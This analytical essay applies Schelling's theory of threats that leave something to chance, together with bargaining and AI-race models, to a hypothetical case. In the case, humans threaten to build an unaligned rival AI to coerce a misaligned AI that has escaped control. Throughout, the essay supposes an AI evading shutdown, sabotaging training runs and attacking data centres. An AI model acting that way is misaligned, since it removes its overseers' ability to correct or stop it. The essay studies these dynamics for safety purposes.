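# Threatening to build an unaligned rival AI as a threat that leaves something to chance

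## The bargaining situation and the problem of credible threats

A threat that leaves something to chance is one whose final execution the threatener does not fully control. The phrase is a chapter title in Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining between adversaries that draws many of its examples from the Cold War. The idea is also relevant to a conflict Schelling did not discuss, in which people who are losing control of one dangerous AI might threaten to race to build a second uncontrollable AI unless the first accepts terms. The second AI could destroy its builders along with its target. Hardly anyone has written about this threat, so the theory has to come from nuclear strategy and political science on the causes of war, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

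### The scenario

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with human ones. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such systems. Developers do not write an AI's goals directly. The system acquires them in training, and the reward used as a training signal may not match what the developers wanted. A goal that looks right in training can also turn out differently in a new environment. And nearly any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, so even an AI with a harmless goal has some reason to compete with people for them.

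The rest of the scenario is assumed. One misaligned system, the incumbent AI, has partly escaped human control. Copies of it run on machines that its developers cannot shut down, and it may have money and human helpers. But it has not won, and humans still hold chip factories, large data centres and the know-how to train another system of similar power. They lack the time or skill to make that second system safe. It would be the rival AI, and it would be aligned with neither humans nor the incumbent.

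The threat works only if humans can finish the rival and the incumbent would dislike the result. The incumbent presumably wants computing power, energy and freedom from interference, and a second AI with different goals would want the same things. The incumbent may be confident of outlasting human institutions but much less confident of beating something as capable as itself. However, an incumbent with hidden access to the data centres could sabotage the training run, and one that expected to get along with the rival would have little to fear from it.

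### Why a deal could exist

Threats are a way of bargaining, so there has to be something to bargain about. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the observation that both sides lose something by fighting. They would both do better to agree in advance on whatever settlement the war would produce, and Fearon sets out to explain why they sometimes fail to.

Goldstein applies the resulting model, known as the bargaining model of war, to humans and AIs. Two sides, A and B, contest a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins the pot with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p, but the fighting destroys a share d. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses the same payoffs. Now suppose the two sides consider a deal that gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A accepts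 if

x ≥ p(1 − d)

and B accepts if

1 − x ≥ (1 − p)(1 − d).

Take even odds, p = 0.5, and a war that destroys a fifth of everything, d = 0.2. Each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. A will take nothing below 0.4, and B will keep nothing below 0.4, which means that B can give A at most 0.6. Any x from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves both sides at least as well off as war would. (Goldstein's text puts the upper end of the range at (1 − p)(1 − d). That is B's own payoff from war. The most that B can concede is 1 minus that amount.)

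There is still a range of possible deals when the odds are uneven. If A has only a 30% chance of winning, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.44, so the deals are worse for A than at even odds. The width of the range is d whatever the odds, because the two sides are bargaining over the damage that peace would avoid.

Goldstein restricts this approach to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. Much weaker systems pose little risk. Much stronger ones have no need to bargain, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. In the model, d goes toward zero and the bargaining range closes. Strategic models don't apply to conflicts this lopsided, like people stepping on ant-hills. Schelling likewise notes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a country with enough force can simply take what it wants. The scenario falls in what Goldstein calls the wide middle, but it may not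 stay there for long if the incumbent keeps gaining power.

A rival AI complicates this limit, though this argument goes beyond Goldstein's. An incumbent AI that had become far stronger than humans would have little to lose from fighting them, but it might still suffer heavy losses against a second AI. If humans could create that second AI, they would make conflict risky for the incumbent again.

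Fearon's argument that a range of possible deals exists assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide whatever they are disputing. Nobody knows an escaped AI's attitude to risk, so the second assumption is a guess. Even if the range exists, the sides may fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win, and each may have reason to exaggerate its strength. In Fearon's example, two players are splitting $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from war, and many splits would satisfy them both. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split would satisfy them both. Goldstein thinks humans are prone to this kind of overconfidence, since many may assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool and so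 be certain of winning.

The other obstacle is commitment. Two sides can identify a deal that both prefer to war but not trust each other to keep it, and shifts in power between them make this problem worse.

The range also doesn't determine who gets what. In Powell's version, B makes a single offer. B knows the least that A will accept, so it offers exactly that and keeps everything saved by not fighting. With even odds and d = 0.2, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6. A would prefer the other end of the range, and it has two ways to get there. It can make the offers itself, or it can make B's alternative to agreement worse. Threatening to build a rival AI is an attempt to worsen B's alternative.

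### Threats, promises and assurances

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, teaches students that a threat is a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise is a pledge to benefit an opponent who goes along. He adds that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because the benefits are then owed, whereas a threat burdens its maker when it fails. This difference is much of the appeal of threatening to build a rival AI, because if the incumbent gives way early enough, nobody has to live with the rival.

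Schelling uses the word more strictly, to mean declaring that you will do something in a given event that you would plainly prefer not to do if the event came about. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is only a warning, since you would want to call them anyway, but telling him that you will shoot is a threat, since you would rather not shoot. Humans facing certain defeat by one AI might prefer gambling on a second AI to submitting to the first. If so, they would be giving a warning, and their task would be to show the incumbent that they meant it. If they would rather submit than gamble, they are making a threat in Schelling's sense, and they have a problem with credibility, which is the degree to which the other side believes they would go through with it.

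Schelling argues that a threat can be believable even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it more than the person threatened. He is rejecting roughly the view of the game theorists Luce and Raiffa. His counterexample is someone who threatens to blow his brains out over another person's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. Whether he gets the toast depends on whether the suit's owner knows that he has arranged to have to do it, not on who would suffer more. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of pedestrians who walk out against the lights and trucks that stop for them. So the fact that a rival AI might harm humans as much as it harmed the incumbent AI, or more, does not by itself make the threat to build it unbelievable.

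Every threat also needs an assurance that the punishment will not come if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only because it implies that someone who stops will not be shot. An incumbent that expected humans to build the rival whatever it did would have reason to attack the data centres and none to accept terms. Coercion also fails if the two sides' interests are completely opposed. As Schelling puts it, coercion requires arranging for the victim to be better off doing what we want once he takes the penalty into account. If humans would settle for nothing short of deleting the incumbent, it is hard to see what they could offer to make it better off complying.

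### Two cars

Schelling distinguishes deterrent threats, which are meant to stop someone from starting something, from compellent threats, which are meant to make someone act or stop what he is already doing. He illustrates deterrence with a driver who parks across a road. Whether to stop or crash is then entirely the choice of the next driver who comes along, and the parked driver doesn't need to do anything more.

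If the approaching driver instead wants the parked car out of his way and threatens to ram it, his position is much weaker, because he still has to decide whether to collide and the parked driver can guess that he would rather brake. To make the threat work, he must go so fast that he can no longer stop and only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Even then, if a car takes longer to start than to stop, the parked driver may not have time to get out of the way.

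Compellent threats are also harder because they need a deadline. An opponent who can put off complying forever will do so. Slantchev gives the example of Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis, who told the Soviets that he was prepared to wait for an answer until hell froze over. Slantchev likes the line but thinks it was bad strategy, since the Soviets could have stalled until their missiles were ready to fire. It can also be unclear how much compliance a compellent threat demands, because "stop where you are" is clear but "go back" leaves open how far.

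Humans could threaten the incumbent in either way. "If you seize another data centre, we will start training a rival" is a deterrent threat. "We are training a rival now, and we will stop when you give back the machines you have taken" is a compellent one. But in the scenario the incumbent is already loose and holds things that humans want back, and Schelling notes that a threat to make someone stop what he is already doing is much like a compellent threat. Most of the demands humans would want to make therefore require compellence, which is harder than deterrence. Delay also hurts humans if the incumbent is using the time to grow.

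### Why would anyone believe it?

Some invented numbers show both the appeal of the threat and the trouble with it. Suppose the humans are A, they have a 10% chance of winning a fight against the incumbent, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the pot. The expected payoffs from fighting are 0.08 for the humans and 0.72 for the incumbent, so the incumbent would concede at most 0.28. Now suppose the humans also build the rival, which has an even chance of taking everything from both of them. Both payoffs fall by half, to 0.04 and 0.36. An incumbent that was sure the humans would do this might concede as much as 0.64 to prevent it.

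But suppose the incumbent refuses. The humans can now fight without the rival and expect 0.08, or build the rival and expect 0.04, so building it would only leave them worse off. The incumbent can work this out as easily as they can, and if it does, it has no reason to concede anything to prevent a step the humans won't take anyway.

Schelling describes the same moment in general terms. Once a threat has failed, it no longer serves a purpose, and both sides would like to find a way out of it. Someone who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window will be believed only if he has somehow left himself no choice. Governments find it particularly hard to make such threats believable. In a later chapter, Schelling describes an anarchist from a Joseph Conrad novel who walks safely past the London police with explosives in his jacket because they are convinced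 that he would set them off. Schelling doubts that the American government could be as convincing, because the Soviets would expect it to reconsider and find some reason to give them another chance.

The people bargaining with an escaped AI would probably resemble that government more than the anarchist, since they would be cabinet members, company directors and engineers with families. The compellent form of the threat makes the problem worse. Schelling remarks that threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves does not work well, because the threat is not believable until the bomb is in the air, and by then the damage is done. Finishing a rival AI would be like throwing the bomb. Schelling's solution was for the threatener to create a risk of disaster and leave the outcome partly to chance. Any such method has to overcome the objection the incumbent would surely raise first, that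 it has little reason to believe a threat that could kill the people making it.

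## The case for the threat: chance makes it believable

The incumbent's objection applies to threats in general. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) says the threatener must make a threat plausible enough for the victim to act on it, even though carrying it out would hurt the threatener. If the punishment is terrible, the victim may act on the threat even when it is far from certain to be carried out. Schelling uses this point in chapters 7 and 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he asks what a threatener can achieve by creating a small chance of disaster.

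### Rocking the boat

Two people are in a boat, and one refuses to row. The second threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both, but the first doesn't believe him. If the second starts rocking the boat, the first has reason to worry. Both still know that the second doesn't want to drown, but a rocking boat can capsize even if nobody decides to tip it. Schelling adds that the rocking has to put the boat in real danger, because just saying that it might tip over is no more convincing than the original threat.

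This goes against Schelling's rule for most threats, that the person making the threat should say he will act, never that he may. Someone who says he may act admits that he may not, and keeps the decision for himself. His opponent can then work out which way he would decide. If he does nothing when the time comes, he confirms the opponent's guess that he wouldn't act. For this reason Schelling is wary of the advice to "keep the enemy guessing". Suppose humans announced that they might train a rival AI, depending on how they felt after the incumbent had defied them. The incumbent would consider what they would prefer at that point, and could ignore the announcement if it expected them to hold back.

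Uncertainty about what will happen frightens an opponent if the threatener is uncertain too. Schelling's example is a government with troops so entangled in or near a neutral country that it can't be sure of staying out of a fight there. An enemy may know that the government wants to stay out and still doubt that it will succeed.

Schelling therefore pictures the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down. The slope is uneven, so neither the person on it nor anyone watching knows how likely the next step is to make him slip. He is roped to his adversary, and brinkmanship means walking onto the slope, where he may fall despite his best efforts and drag the adversary with him. If the brink were the edge of a cliff, he could stand there firmly and decide whether to jump, so going closer would frighten nobody who thought him sane.

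Schelling thought that in the Cold War the chance came from the ordinary failings of governments and machines. A radar could give a false alarm, or an officer could panic. Even a calm government's choice in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, or on someone with delegated authority who would decide differently from the president. Soviet aggression would put American forces on alert, which would make such mistakes more likely. Aggression therefore raised the risk of a war that neither side had chosen, and that risk could deter even Soviet leaders who were sure the United States would never start a war on purpose. The threat could exist without the Americans noticing it. Getting away with aggression once would not discredit the threat, just as surviving one turn of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

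To raise this kind of risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure that events will stay under control. It can't raise the risk by announcing it. Schelling says it would be absurd for a government to tell its enemy that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

### How large should the risk be?

Chance also lets a threatener scale down a threat that is too large. Schelling imagines someone who would like to threaten with tear gas but has only a grenade. He can threaten a certain chance that the grenade will go off. Scaling down is useful because threats sometimes fail and may then have to be carried out. If they always worked, an excessive threat would do no more harm than a smaller one. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, conclude that the risk of error forces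 a strategist to use the smallest threat that will work.

Schelling uses the term "fractional threat" for a threat to punish with some probability below one, and he works out how large that probability should be. In his game, the side under threat moves first and the threatener second. In the AI version, the incumbent AI decides whether to comply or defy, and the humans have committed in advance to a probability π that defiance will lead to the release of a rival. Each side scores the outcomes on its own scale, with 1 for its favorite outcome and 0 for its second favorite.

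| Outcome | Humans | Incumbent AI |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent complies | 1 | 0 |
| The incumbent defies and no rival appears | 0 | 1 |
| The incumbent defies and the rival gets loose | −Y | −X |

This example uses invented values, X = 9 and Y = 100. X = 9 means that the incumbent would lose nine times as much by going from compliance to punishment as it would gain by defying successfully. Y = 100 means that, compared with simply being defied, the humans would lose a hundred times as much from a loose rival as they would gain from compliance. Each side's gains and losses are measured on a separate scale, so the numbers do not show which side would suffer more.

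The incumbent gets 0 if it complies. If it defies, it gets 1 with probability 1 − π and −X with probability π. It does better to comply if

(1 − π) − πX < 0,

which rearranges to

π > 1/(1 + X).

The risk must exceed this minimum to influence the incumbent. When X = 9, the minimum is 0.10. The more the incumbent has to lose, the lower the minimum.

The humans have to allow for failure. Let P be the chance that the incumbent defies them for reasons unrelated to the size of π. They may have misjudged its preferences, or their message may not get through. The incumbent may already have committed itself, or may have lost the ability to comply. With probability 1 − P the threat works and the humans get 1. With probability P it fails, and they then face a risk π of losing Y. Their expected score is

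(1 − P) − PπY.

With no threat at all, the incumbent defies them, they do nothing about it, and they score 0. So the threat is worth making only if

π < (1 − P)/(PY).

With Y = 100 and P = 0.05, the upper limit on π is 0.95/5 = 0.19, and π may lie anywhere between 0.10 and 0.19.

Within that range, the humans should choose a risk just above the minimum. In this model, a larger risk doesn't make compliance more likely, but it increases their expected loss if the threat fails. Their expected score is 0.45 at π = 0.10 and zero at π = 0.19. If they threatened certain punishment, with π = 1, it would be −4.05, far worse than making no threat. At π = 0.10, the overall chance of a catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 200.

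The range closes quickly as failure becomes more likely. With P = 0.10 the ceiling drops to 0.09, which is below the floor, so no threat is worth making. The floor and ceiling meet at a failure rate of one in eleven. In general, for a threat to be worth making, the odds of failure, P/(1 − P), have to be smaller than (1 + X)/Y. Humans bargaining with an escaped AI would know little about its preferences, and it is hard to see how they could tell a 5% chance of having misjudged it from a 10% chance.

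Schelling points out that P might depend on π. His model fits two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money and respond to the risk of arrest, and those who steal for fun and can't be deterred. If burglars differ by degrees, a higher risk of arrest deters more of them. Likewise, humans who were unsure of X would have a reason to go somewhat above the floor, using up the small margin beneath the ceiling.

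### Accidents

A watchdog that threatens trespassers may bite a visitor, and a gun pointed at a burglar may go off before the burglar can surrender. Schelling allows for this by supposing that the punishment strikes a compliant opponent with probability aπ, in proportion to the risk that defiance would bring. Setting aside the other kind of failure, the humans' expected score is now (1 − aπ) − aπY, which is above zero only if

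π < 1/(a(1 + Y)).

With Y = 100 and a = 0.05, this ceiling is about 0.198, so a threat is possible. Raising a to 0.10 lowers the ceiling to about 0.099, just under the floor, which rules out a threat.

Schelling treats the two dangers separately, but they are worse together. If either P or a is 0.05 and the other is zero, a threat can still be worth making. If both are 0.05, the humans' expected score at π = 0.10 is about −0.03, so they would do slightly better to make no threat.

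For a rival AI, an accident might be a half-finished system escaping after the incumbent has already accepted terms. This possibility hurts the humans both directly and by making compliance less attractive to the incumbent. Schelling leaves the floor unchanged, but if the incumbent takes the accident risk into account, the floor rises to 1/(1 + (1 − a)X), or about 0.105 in the example.

### Running the risk until the other side complies

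So far the humans have threatened a risk that would begin only if the incumbent defied them. A compellent threat often has to work differently, and Schelling notes that it tends to mean inflicting the punishment until the other side acts. A sane person wouldn't do this if the punishment were a certain disaster for both sides, but he might if it were a moderate shared risk and the other side could comply before too much of it had built up.

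Schelling's example is a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will keep it there until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car speeds up. Once it does, both are in danger for at least as long as it takes to throw the gun out and slow down, so the driver has to find a speed whose risk he can accept for that long. He also needs the danger to rise gradually, because he would have nothing to threaten with if the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty.

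Schelling's ideal device is a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. Once a day the wheel spins, and on certain results the box sets off total war. Its owner tells the Soviets the odds and proves that he can't stop it until they have met his demands. He only has to convince them that the box works, not that he would choose war.

Schelling also gives a messier example, in which a European country with a few nuclear weapons wants the Soviets out of Hungary. The Soviets ignore its threat to devastate their country, since carrying it out would be suicide. So the country sends one missile a day over Soviet territory, with a random device that may set off the warhead anywhere along the way. The explosions may do direct damage, but Schelling thinks the main pressure comes from the risk of general war. With missiles exploding now and then and the Soviets responding as they feel they must,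 neither government can be sure it knows how to prevent one.

A deterrent threat that is too large may do no harm, because nothing happens unless the opponent takes the forbidden action. A compellent threat that leaves something to chance puts both sides at risk immediately, so a large one may destroy them before the opponent has had time to comply. Schelling therefore considers it necessary to keep the probability of disaster small.

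Even small probabilities add up. If the risk in any one week is r, the chance of disaster within n weeks is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At 1% a week, that is about 10% after 10 weeks, 23% after 26 weeks and 41% after a year.

The same invented numbers can be applied to bargaining, though Schelling does not take the calculation this far. An incumbent with X = 9 prefers complying to any total risk above 10%. At 1% a week, the total passes 10% in the eleventh week. If the incumbent believes the humans will keep going for at least eleven weeks, it should comply at the start, and the humans will have run the risk only for as long as compliance takes. But with Y = 100, the humans can accept a total risk of just under 1%, which a single week already slightly exceeds. Cutting the weekly risk to 0.1% would give the incumbent nine weeks to comply before the total passed the humans' limit. However, the incumbent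 would then have to believe that the humans were prepared to go on for 106 weeks, more than two years.

If the humans can stop whenever they like, the incumbent may hold out, hoping they will. Schelling accepts that starting a risky process does not by itself win such a war of nerves, but he thinks it helps, because the side that only had to sit still and refuse now has to endure the danger too.

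### Small gambles without commitment

The owner of the black box can't switch it off. Dixit and colleagues consider this essential to brinkmanship, which they call "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The threatener sets the probability but must give up control over the outcome, because anyone free to choose at the last moment would hold back.

Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, find that a threat can sometimes work even if the threatener remains free not to carry it out. They build on Shavell and Spier's study of threats by people who can't commit themselves to following through. In that study, if carrying out the threat would leave the threatener any worse off, the victim pays nothing, even if the two will deal with each other forever. Schwarz and Sonin get the same result when the threatener can choose only between peace and all-out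 war. They then add a third option, a visible, repeatable act that leads to war with some probability p below one.

There is now an equilibrium in which the victim makes a steady stream of payments. If it ever pays too little, the threatener takes the risky step, and keeps taking it at short intervals until the payments resume. The threatener is willing to do this because, if it let one missed payment pass, the victim would conclude that it would let others pass and would stop paying for good. So each time, the threatener weighs a small chance of war against the loss of all future payments. If each step has a 1% chance of starting a war (p = 0.01), the gamble is worth taking as long as the threatener would lose less in a war than 99 times what the payments are worth. The payments can be worth nearly as much as everything the victim would lose in a war.

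One historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who had a copy of Louis XV's secret correspondence, including preparations for an invasion of Britain. D'Eon demanded money and permission to stay in England, and threatened to give the letters to the English. The king saw little reason to agree, because publishing them would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the text and some vague hints, any of which might have led the English to look for the documents. The French government granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay.

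The result depends on conditions that may be hard to reproduce. Both sides have to see every risky act, and the threatener has to be able to repeat it at short notice. If humans could act only once every few months, very small gambles would not frighten the victim. The model also has several equilibria. In one, the victim pays nothing, expects no punishment and gets none. In others, the threatener gambles at regular intervals even though everyone is behaving as expected. The theory doesn't determine which of these equilibria rational players would reach.

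### From nuclear war to a rival AI

In the AI case, π is the chance that a race to build a rival ends with the rival outside human control. P covers cases where humans have misread the incumbent's goals or where its scattered copies cannot agree to comply. Y depends partly on how bad the humans' future would be if they let the incumbent do what it wants.

Much would be left to chance. Developers can't fully predict what a training run will produce or when a system will become able to escape, and the people in charge, in several countries at once, would be frightened and short of time. As in the Soviet case, the threat might exist without anyone adopting it as a policy. If an incumbent attacked a data centre, it could set off crash programmes in places where no government could stop them, and it might hold back if it foresaw this.

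The chance is hard to measure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states racing toward superintelligence, uses a risk of 15%, taken from expert surveys that the paper warns have significant model uncertainty. This figure falls between the 0.10 and 0.19 of the worked example, but that is little reassurance because it describes the arrival of superintelligence in general. A system whose builders already knew they could not control it would presumably be more dangerous. The estimate is also too uncertain for humans to determine whether the real risk falls within a window nine percentage points wide.

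Nuclear war would have devastated both superpowers, but a rival AI might spare one side. Suppose a loose rival was certain to ruin the humans but had only an even chance of seriously harming the incumbent. The humans would have to double π from 0.10 to 0.20 to produce the same fear, which exceeds their ceiling of 0.19.

For the threat to work, the danger must also fall when the incumbent complies and the humans stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it would. It compares a nuclear standoff with a race between states to build artificial general intelligence. In the standoff, each side can survive by waiting, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the race, waiting does not lower the chance of a global catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect a player's decision to deploy. The model does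 not include an escaped AI, but if the humans making the threat could not stop other developers from finishing a rival anyway, the incumbent would gain little by giving in.

Some people who work on security doubt that deterrence applies to an escaped AI. Deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a highly capable, uncontrolled system is unlikely to do so in the way deterrence assumes. Sanctions, legal liability and even military force might not work on it. A rival competing for the same computing power is a different sort of punishment, but if the incumbent doesn't respond to threats, P is close to one and no value of π will help. The argument depends on the incumbent being the sort of AI described in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*,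 which is capable enough to try to seize power but unsure of succeeding, and might cooperate if it had the option.

Such an AI could take risks of its own. Dixit and colleagues call the traditional account of brinkmanship oversimplified because only one side makes threats in it, and they model the Cuban crisis as a contest in which both sides raise the danger. An incumbent could respond to a training run by attacking something humans depend on, then wait to see which side stopped first.

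Still, Schelling's argument answers the objection that no one would believe a threat to build something that could kill its builders. The incumbent only has to believe that humans have started something that might produce a rival despite their best efforts, and that complying would let them end it. It doesn't have to believe that they would ever choose to release one. At most, this supports the claim that humans could use a risk they were willing to run to win concessions that a threat of certain disaster would not. Those concessions could in principle be very large if the risky steps were visible and easy to repeat, even if the humans had no way to bind themselves to carry out a threat.

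Whether they should make the threat depends heavily on Y. With Y = 100, a one-in-ten chance of failure was enough to rule it out. If Y were 10, with everything else unchanged and accidents ignored, the threat would be worth making at any chance of failure below one half.

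## The objection that humans would never carry it out

Schelling's argument explains how humans might start building an unaligned rival AI, but not why they would continue after the incumbent AI had refused their terms. Finishing the rival would then only add a second dangerous system to a world that already had one, so rational humans would cancel the project, and the incumbent could foresee this.

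Vague terms make this worse. Schelling points out that if the threatener has left himself any room for judgment, both sides will want to conclude that the threat doesn't quite apply. A training run leaves plenty of room because it may last for months, and the humans could stop on any day for another round of talks.

Threatening a small risk instead of a certainty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the humans would rather give in than have a rival loose, a 10% chance of a loose rival is a tenth as bad for them as a certainty. It is still worse than no chance, and once the AI has refused their demand, taking the risk gains them nothing. The owner of Schelling's black box avoids this difficulty because he can't switch it off, but humans who can switch off their project need some other reason to continue.

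Humans might carry out the threat to protect their reputation. Schelling notes that a threatener may accept a loss to teach the other side a lesson, and in Schwarz and Sonin's model the threatener keeps taking small risks to protect future payments. But a lesson is useful only if the two sides will deal with each other again. That could happen after the first week of a training run. Once the rival has escaped, the humans may have nothing left to bargain with.

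The incumbent AI can also act before humans threaten it. Schelling thinks the best defense against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone makes the threat, since the other side then has neither a commitment to retaliate nor a reason to. An AI that has spread to machines its developers can't reach has already done much of what the threat would be meant to prevent.

### What Y depends on

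The objection is right about some situations and wrong about others. In the earlier model, Y compared what the humans would lose from a loose rival with what they would gain from the incumbent's compliance. It can be broken down into three values:

Y = (value of giving in − value if the rival gets loose) / (value of compliance − value of giving in)

The table shows three cases, with invented values from 0 (worst for the humans) to 100 (best). The column on failure assumes that the humans threaten a risk of about 10%, the smallest risk that would influence an incumbent with X = 9.

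| Case | Giving in | Compliance | Rival loose | Y | Threat worth making if the chance of failure is | Would humans build after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much to gain | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | below 95% | No |
| Little to gain | 50 | 55 | 0 | 10 | below 50% | No |
| Nothing left to lose | 0 | 60 | 5 | −0.08 | anything short of certainty | Yes |

A loose rival is equally bad in the first two cases, but Y is twenty times as large in the second because the incumbent would treat people tolerably even if they gave in. They are therefore risking 50 points to gain 5. The Y of 100 used earlier would require something like 50 for giving in, 50.5 for compliance and 0 for the rival. A very large Y may therefore mean that the humans are demanding something that hardly matters to them. They can lower Y by demanding more, but the incumbent loses more by meeting a bigger demand, which lowers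 X and so raises the risk needed to influence it.

Whether the threat is worth making depends on the size of Y. If the threat has a 10% chance of failing, making it raises the humans' expected result from 20 to about 56 in the first case, but only from 50 to 54 in the second.

Whether the humans would carry out the threat depends only on whether Y is positive or negative. If Y is positive, they would rather give in than release the rival, so they will give in if the incumbent refuses. This holds even in the first case, where making the threat is very favorable on average, because releasing the rival after a refusal would take the humans from 20 to 0. Showing that the threat would benefit them on average therefore doesn't answer the objection. It shows only that they would benefit from being able to bind themselves. They would still need a way to do that, and perhaps a reason to keep a commitment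 that had become suicidal.

### Nothing left to lose

In the third case, giving in is worth 0 to the humans and a loose rival is worth 5. The 5 might represent a one-in-ten chance that the two AIs would hold each other in check and leave humans with a future worth 50. Because even that small chance is better than giving in, the humans would carry out the threat after a refusal even if they hadn't committed to it beforehand.

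This would be a warning in Schelling's sense. He says that someone making an ordinary threat first changes his own incentives so that he will want to carry it out, and then in effect warns the other side. Humans with nothing left to lose can skip the first step because they would already have the incentive.

The humans would also need to value compliance above the rival. If they expected the incumbent to break any deal within a year, its compliance might be worth only 3 to them. They would then build the rival whether or not the incumbent complied, so it would have no reason to comply.

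Even if their warning is believable, the humans may get much less than the 60 in the table. The incumbent could reject their terms but offer to leave them a future worth 6 instead of nothing. Giving in would then be better than releasing the rival, Y would be slightly positive, and the humans would have no reason to continue. As in Powell's version of bargaining, the incumbent would be offering just enough to prevent a fight. The humans are believable because they have nothing left to lose, but they may get barely more than the gamble on a rival was worth.

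People who had surrendered could not enforce such an offer, so they might not trust it. However, *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives a reason to think that surrender might be survivable. In Thompson's simple model, a misaligned superintelligence that wants resources refrains from taking everything, under what Thompson calls surprisingly weak conditions. The paper draws partly on the idea of an all-encompassing interest, which is that a ruler who expects to keep taking a share of what people produce has a reason to keep them productive. If this is right, giving in could be worth well above zero. The threat to build a rival would then be less believable, because the humans would have more to lose.

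However, the threat can work even if the incumbent is unsure that the humans are desperate. With X = 9, it does better to comply if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that they would release the rival. Here the chance comes from the incumbent's uncertainty about what the humans want.

Humans who would give in therefore have a reason to look desperate. Schelling says a threatener can bluff by persuading the other side that carrying out the threat would do him little harm, or by pretending to mistakenly believe this. He can also pretend to want revenge so badly that he doesn't care about the harm to himself, though Schelling suspects that this works best for people who really are vengeful. All of these bluffs would be hard to pull off against an AI that could read its opponents' email.

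### A race that ruin does not deter

Another reply is that companies and governments already race to build AI that they think might ruin everyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that this can be rational. If Tan's reasoning applied to the threat, the incumbent could expect humans to keep building the rival no matter how dangerous it was.

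In the model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. A safe AGI is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that. The system is safe with probability q. If it isn't, each player suffers a catastrophe costing D. The leader also pays an investment cost I. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

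Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

To decide whether to go first, a player compares the two. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives

(1 − 2S)qV − I.

The catastrophe has disappeared from the comparison, because the player would suffer it equally in either position. As long as S is below one half, it is better to lead whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)q).

Leading may still be a terrible prospect. The leader's own payoff is positive only if

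V > (I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q).

When V is between the first and second thresholds, the players race to deploy a system they expect will make them worse off. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

With the invented values S = 0 (the winner takes everything), q = 0.5, I = 10, D = 200 and V = 100, the leader expects −60 and the follower −100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers leading to following by 40. If the catastrophe is twice as bad (D = 400), the payoffs fall to −160 and −200, and leading is still better by 40. The players race once V exceeds 20, whatever the size of D. Doubling D only raises the value of V at which deployment would be worthwhile in itself, from 220 to 420, so the suicide region grows.

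Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the model and finds that in a winner-takes-all race the region exists whenever the expected damage is above zero. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument more plainly. According to the article, states accept the risk of extinction as part of competing because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gets the prize.

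This reasoning is hard to apply to the threat because the humans may have nothing to win. A player in Tan's model races for the chance of owning a safe AGI, but the rival AI is by assumption a system that nobody can align, so q is zero or close to it. As q approaches zero, the value of V needed to justify racing goes to infinity. At q = 0, the leader gets −D − I and the follower gets −D, so by Tan's formula nobody should enter the race.

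Some builders might not believe that the rival was uncontrollable. If they gave themselves a 1% chance of making it safe, with I still at 10, they would race for any prize worth more than 1,000, and control of the world might seem worth more than that. Tan describes a "saviour premium", an extra reason to go first for a player who thinks its own system is safer than its competitor's. The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success, so a worse catastrophe makes such a player more eager to race. Developers who thought the incumbent was certain to cause catastrophe, and gave their own system a 10% chance of turning out well, would count a tenth of D in favor of building it. The most believable threat might therefore come from people who thought they could control the rival.

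Another difficulty is that the humans' choice differs from the one in Tan's model. In the model, the catastrophe cancels out of the decision because a player who holds back expects the other to deploy an equally dangerous system. The humans face the danger from the incumbent whether or not they build a rival, so that danger also cancels, at least roughly. But if nobody else is building a rival, they can remove the danger from theirs by stopping work on it, so that danger counts fully against building.

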